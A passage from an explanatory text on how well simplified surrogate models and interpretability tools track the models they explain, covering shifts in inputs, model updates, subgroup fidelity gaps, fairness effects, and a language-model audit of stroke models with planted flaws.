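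Friedman and colleagues think the compressed lists kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth, but lost finer details that the original model needs in unfamiliar cases.

A similar gap appeared in networks that had learned to predict the next character of Java code. Compressing a single attention head changed the predictions more often in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the same function. With one head compressed, the simplified and original networks agreed on these words 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. But deeper nesting in Java made no visible difference, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. A builder therefore can't assume that a surrogate will be equally reliable on every kind of new input.

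Rai, Geva and Yao later found the same problem in larger models (*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, 2026). They looked for circuits that can do a task on their own. One task lists objects in boxes and asks what a particular box contains. A circuit scores 1 if it prefers the right answer to a wrong one as strongly as the whole model does, and 0 if it does no better than a model with every part disabled. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found using questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

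Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants across three models. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

Including every variant in the data is one remedy, but it can make the explanation harder to interpret. When Rai and colleagues mixed the box questions with simple addition, they found one circuit that scored 0.70 on boxes and 0.92 on addition, at least as good as the circuits found separately for each task. Those separate circuits scored close to zero or below on each other's task. The combined circuit consisted almost entirely of connections from those two, so a researcher could mistake two methods for one.

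Explainers that read activations have a similar weakness. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, give a geometric account of it. A transcoder rebuilds activations from a fixed set of directions, which it learns from familiar text. Text in another language may produce activations that point elsewhere. In the simplest case, the familiar activations lie along one line and the new ones lie along another, at an angle θ to the first. The transcoder can rebuild only the part along the old line, so it loses a share

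sin²θ

of the activation's squared length. That is 3% at 10 degrees and 25% at 30 degrees.

To remedy this, Lim and colleagues rotate the transcoder's directions to fit activations from the new inputs, then adjust them slightly. This requires no labels and doesn't change the original model. In their tests, it matched or outperformed retraining the explainer on the new inputs. Each feature still activates on the same inputs, but its direction has changed, so its effect may have changed too. Lim and colleagues warn that a feature's old meaning may no longer apply.

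### An original updated since the fit

Changes to the language models behind commercial interfaces are fairly common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 language-model services from ten providers hourly for over four months. At six providers, which ran 147 of the services, they found 36 likely changes, or slightly more than one per service per year. Some of these may have been changes to software or hardware, which can also affect outputs.

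Chauvin and colleagues repeatedly send a model the single letter "x" and record the log-probabilities of the first token of its reply. These fluctuate even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers compare the averages from two periods and check whether they differ by more than they would if the measurements were shuffled between the periods. The test can detect a single step of further training, and running it every hour at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year.

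However, it needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a popular gateway, provided. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that uses only the text of the replies. It searches for "border inputs", on which a tiny change to the model can greatly alter the output, and then monitors the replies to them. This costs about a thirtieth as much as other methods that rely on text alone.

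A detected change means the surrogate needs retesting, though it may still be accurate. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (Ozechi, 2026) measured how much explanations degrade when a fraud detector is replaced. Each explanation ranked the features behind a score, and Ozechi took the rankings from the detector's own structure instead of a surrogate. To test a ranking, Ozechi replaced its top five features with typical values and recorded how much the detector's score changed.

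After Ozechi retrained the detector on newer payments, feature rankings from the old detector moved the new detector's score 72% to 77% as far as fresh rankings did, while five random features moved it about 5% as far. The old explanations were therefore out of date but still useful. The loss appeared in the first period after the switch and didn't grow over the next three. Rankings for a detector that Ozechi never retrained also lost about 9% of their effect by the last period, as the payments changed. These results come from one dataset and one kind of detector, so the size of the loss may be quite different for a loan model.

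Model updates matter more when people act on an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations Under Concept Drift* (2026) reports that advice about how to get a different decision can become much less reliable as the model changes, even if it was robust at first. An applicant refused a loan might spend six months raising her income by the 2,000 the bank suggested, then find that the new model requires 5,000.

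*A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) uses the term "update opacity" for users' difficulty in understanding how or why an update changed a medical model. Comparing surrogates fitted before and after the update is not enough to resolve this, because two surrogates of the same model can also differ. The builder should fit at least two surrogates to the old version, using fresh samples, to see how large a difference arises without any update.

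### How an average hides a subgroup

Any of these problems may affect only a small group of inputs, and an overall fidelity score can hide it. Suppose the original's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, which is a variance of 2.25. For 10% of applicants, the original adds 1.0 to the log-odds. The surrogate misses this shift but is otherwise perfect. A least-squares fit spreads the error out, so the surrogate is 0.9 too low for the affected applicants and 0.1 too high for everyone else. The error variance is

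0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

and R² is 1 − 0.09/2.25 = 0.96. If the shift affected only 2% of applicants, R² would be 0.99.

The error is large for the people it affects. If the original gives one of them a default probability of 50%, the surrogate gives 29%. The builder can detect the error by testing the surrogate on this group alone, but only if they know which group to test. R² then falls to 0.64, assuming the group's log-odds vary as much as everyone else's.

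### Unequal fidelity between groups

Sex and race are obvious groupings to test. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan and colleagues fitted several kinds of surrogate to models trained on four datasets. The table shows how many percentage points lower the surrogates' agreement with a neural network was for the worst-served group than overall.

| Data | Outcome predicted | Groups | LIME | Additive model | Decision tree |
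|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records (Adult) | Income above $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Law school | Passing the bar exam | Race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Intensive care | Death | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Criminal justice | Reoffending | Race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

LIME's overall fidelity was above 85% in every case, so a builder who looked only at that figure would have missed the 21-point gap for law students. Such large gaps aren't inevitable, since the other datasets didn't have them.

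The group with the lowest agreement between surrogate and original isn't always a minority. On the census records, LIME's agreement with the network was 20.6 points lower for one sex than for the other, but only 6.9 points below the overall figure. The sex with lower agreement must therefore make up about two-thirds of the records, which in this dataset means men.

A surrogate's fidelity can differ between groups even if it never receives information about group membership. Suppose a surrogate agrees with a lender's model on 96% of employees but only 76% of self-employed applicants. If 10% of one ethnic group and 40% of another are self-employed, its fidelity is 94% for the first group and 88% for the second. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) found this pattern in explanations written by language models. Certain feature values triggered errors regardless of the person's group,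 but those values were more common in some groups than in others. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) separates gender from such differences by using pairs of sentences identical except for words such as "she" and "he".

Unequal errors can also make the original look fairer than it is. Suppose the original approves 70% of men and 50% of women, while the surrogate approves 68% and 60%. The surrogate's approval rate is 2 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 8. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the change in the gap always equals the difference between the groups' average errors, here 12 points. An auditor comparing approval rates should therefore use the original's decisions.

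Balagopalan and colleagues tried several remedies, with mixed results. When the original was a neural network, giving more weight to the samples LIME got wrong reduced the gaps on three of the four datasets. Balancing the groups in the data used to fit the trees made no consistent difference. Retraining the law-school network to treat racial groups more equally cut the average gap between groups in the tree's agreement with the network from 7.4 points to 0.8. But the gap in fidelity measured by AUC, which depends on how the surrogate ranks people, rose from 5.8 points to 7.0.

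SHAP had no gap when it used every feature, because its attributions add up to the original's output by design. The gaps grew when Balagopalan and colleagues limited SHAP and LIME to fewer features, as people often do to keep explanations short.

They also simulated an admissions officer who relies on a model and its explanations. Larger gaps in fidelity led to larger differences between men and women in how often the officer made the right decision. The assumptions about how explanations influence people came from studies of a different task, so the simulation shows a plausible harm but not how large it would be.

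### An audit of stroke models with planted flaws

Liu and Yang's audit of stroke models tested whether a language model could find a hidden subgroup without knowing where to look. They used data from 11,749 patients in a trial from the 1990s to train eight models: four kinds, each predicting two outcomes. They then made three flawed copies of each, for a total of 32 models, 24 of them with one planted flaw. There were three kinds of flaw, with eight examples of each:

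- **A missed subgroup.** The copy's log-odds were 1.0 too low for a particular group, such as patients aged 80 or over with a certain stroke syndrome. The groups contained 6% to 13% of patients.
- **A reversed effect.** An established risk factor, such as drowsiness, lowered the predicted risk instead of raising it.
- **An implausible step.** The log-odds jumped or fell by 1.0 at an arbitrary cut-off, such as an age of 69.

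GPT-6 Astra audited each model three times. It could run code and send the model any input, but it received only the log-odds in return. The prompt listed the kinds of problem to report but didn't mention that anyone had planted them.

Its surrogates were longer than the analyst's but matched the originals more closely. They did best on logistic regressions (a mean R² of 0.995) and worst on neural networks (0.941). The planted subgroups were about the size of the one in the arithmetic above, so even the overall mean of 0.976 doesn't guarantee that a surrogate includes them. The required format allowed products of only two features, so a surrogate couldn't exactly represent a shift that applied only to patients with three particular symptoms. GPT-6 Astra nevertheless found every planted subgroup in every run, because it also had to list problems separately.

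GPT-6 Astra missed the flaw in only three of its 72 runs on flawed models, all on the model with the smallest reversed effect. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the 72 runs amount to only 24 cases. The purpose-written script missed none, but the people who wrote it knew exactly what kinds of flaw to look for and gave it a list of established risk factors, whereas GPT-6 Astra had to supply that medical knowledge itself.

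The main weakness was the number of other problems it reported. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 655 failed. To pass, a reported step or subgroup effect had to average at least 0.25 in log-odds and run in the stated direction. A report of a risk factor working backwards passed if the factor lowered the predicted risk on average. Liu and Yang later sorted the failures into three groups.

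| Result of a closer look | Reports |
|---|---|
| Present on average, but smaller than 0.25 | 412 |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 |
| Not found in the model | 164 |

Nearly all of the 412 small effects were steps in models built from decision trees, whose predictions naturally move in steps. Their median size was 0.15, enough to raise a risk from 50% to 54%. The 164 reports that Liu and Yang couldn't confirm are more serious, though some may be true of the particular imaginary patients that GPT-6 Astra tested.

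The order of the list helped only when there was a serious flaw to find. In 68 of the 69 successful runs, GPT-6 Astra listed the planted flaw first. But it also listed problems in 21 of 24 runs on the unmodified models. There, the first problem passed the check in only 6 runs and was not found at all in 11. An auditor who doesn't know whether a model is flawed therefore can't trust the first item without checking it. Liu and Yang suggest that the language model propose problems and a program check each one on the original before a person reads it.

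Claims about patients need a further check against outcomes. Few of the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the models held in later patients. Of the relationships it found that also passed a test on the training data, 33% held, about the same as the 30% for relationships found by an ordinary statistical search.

Liu and Yang also gave GPT-6 Astra the weights of the two unmodified neural networks. This barely improved its surrogates, whose mean R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. A surrogate has to reproduce outputs, and GPT-6 Astra could already get the exact output for any input by querying the network. With the weights, it would have had to calculate the same outputs itself. Liu and Yang report that in an earlier study of simulated networks, a language model's success also depended on being able to compute, not on seeing the weights. The new comparison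 covers only two small networks with 25 inputs each, and the task didn't require explaining how they worked internally, where the weights could matter much more.

### Handling disagreement in use

A bank can catch many wrong explanations by running both models on every live application. The original has to run anyway, and a small surrogate adds almost no computation. If the two decisions differ, the surrogate's explanation is wrong for that applicant, and the bank should withhold it. This partly answers Rudin's objection that people can't tell whether their case is one of the exceptions, since the bank can see when the decisions differ. Comparing decisions doesn't catch a surrogate that reaches the same decision for a different reason, so the bank still has to test the stated reason on the original.

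If the original produces scores, the bank can also flag applicants whose surrogate score is far from the original's. In the earlier example, the surrogate was off by 0.9 for the affected applicants and by 0.1 for everyone else, so a limit of 0.5 would flag all the affected applicants and no one else. Real errors won't separate so neatly, and lowering the limit to catch more bad explanations will also withhold more good ones.

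If the bank withholds an explanation, the applicant still needs some account of the decision. The bank could fit a local surrogate around the case, or look for a change to the application that would reverse the original model's decision and report that. It should also record how often it withholds explanations from each group. Given the fidelity figures above, 6% of applicants in one ethnic group and 12% in the other would get no explanation from the global surrogate.

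The flagged cases can help the builder improve the surrogate. A small decision tree fitted to predict which applications get flagged may show that most come from, say, self-employed people with large loans. The builder can then add a rule for these cases or fit a separate surrogate to them. If most of the flagged cases are close to the cut-off, a more complicated surrogate may not be worth the loss of readability.

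A rise in the rate of disagreement can also indicate that the original model or the applicants have changed. If the models normally disagree on 5% of cases and the bank handles 1,000 applications a day, it should expect about 50 disagreements, with a standard deviation of about 7. If there are 80 one day, the bank can look for the cause by resubmitting a fixed set of old applications to the original. If its answers to those have changed, someone has updated the model. If they haven't, the new applicants probably differ from the old ones, and the builder should add some of their applications to the surrogate's fitting data.

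After an update to the original model, the builder should refit the surrogate and repeat all the tests before anyone uses its explanations. Ozechi recommends linking each explanation to the version of the model that produced the decision. Someone who appeals in June against a refusal in March needs an explanation of the March model, so the bank should keep the old surrogate and, if possible, a working copy of the model it describes.
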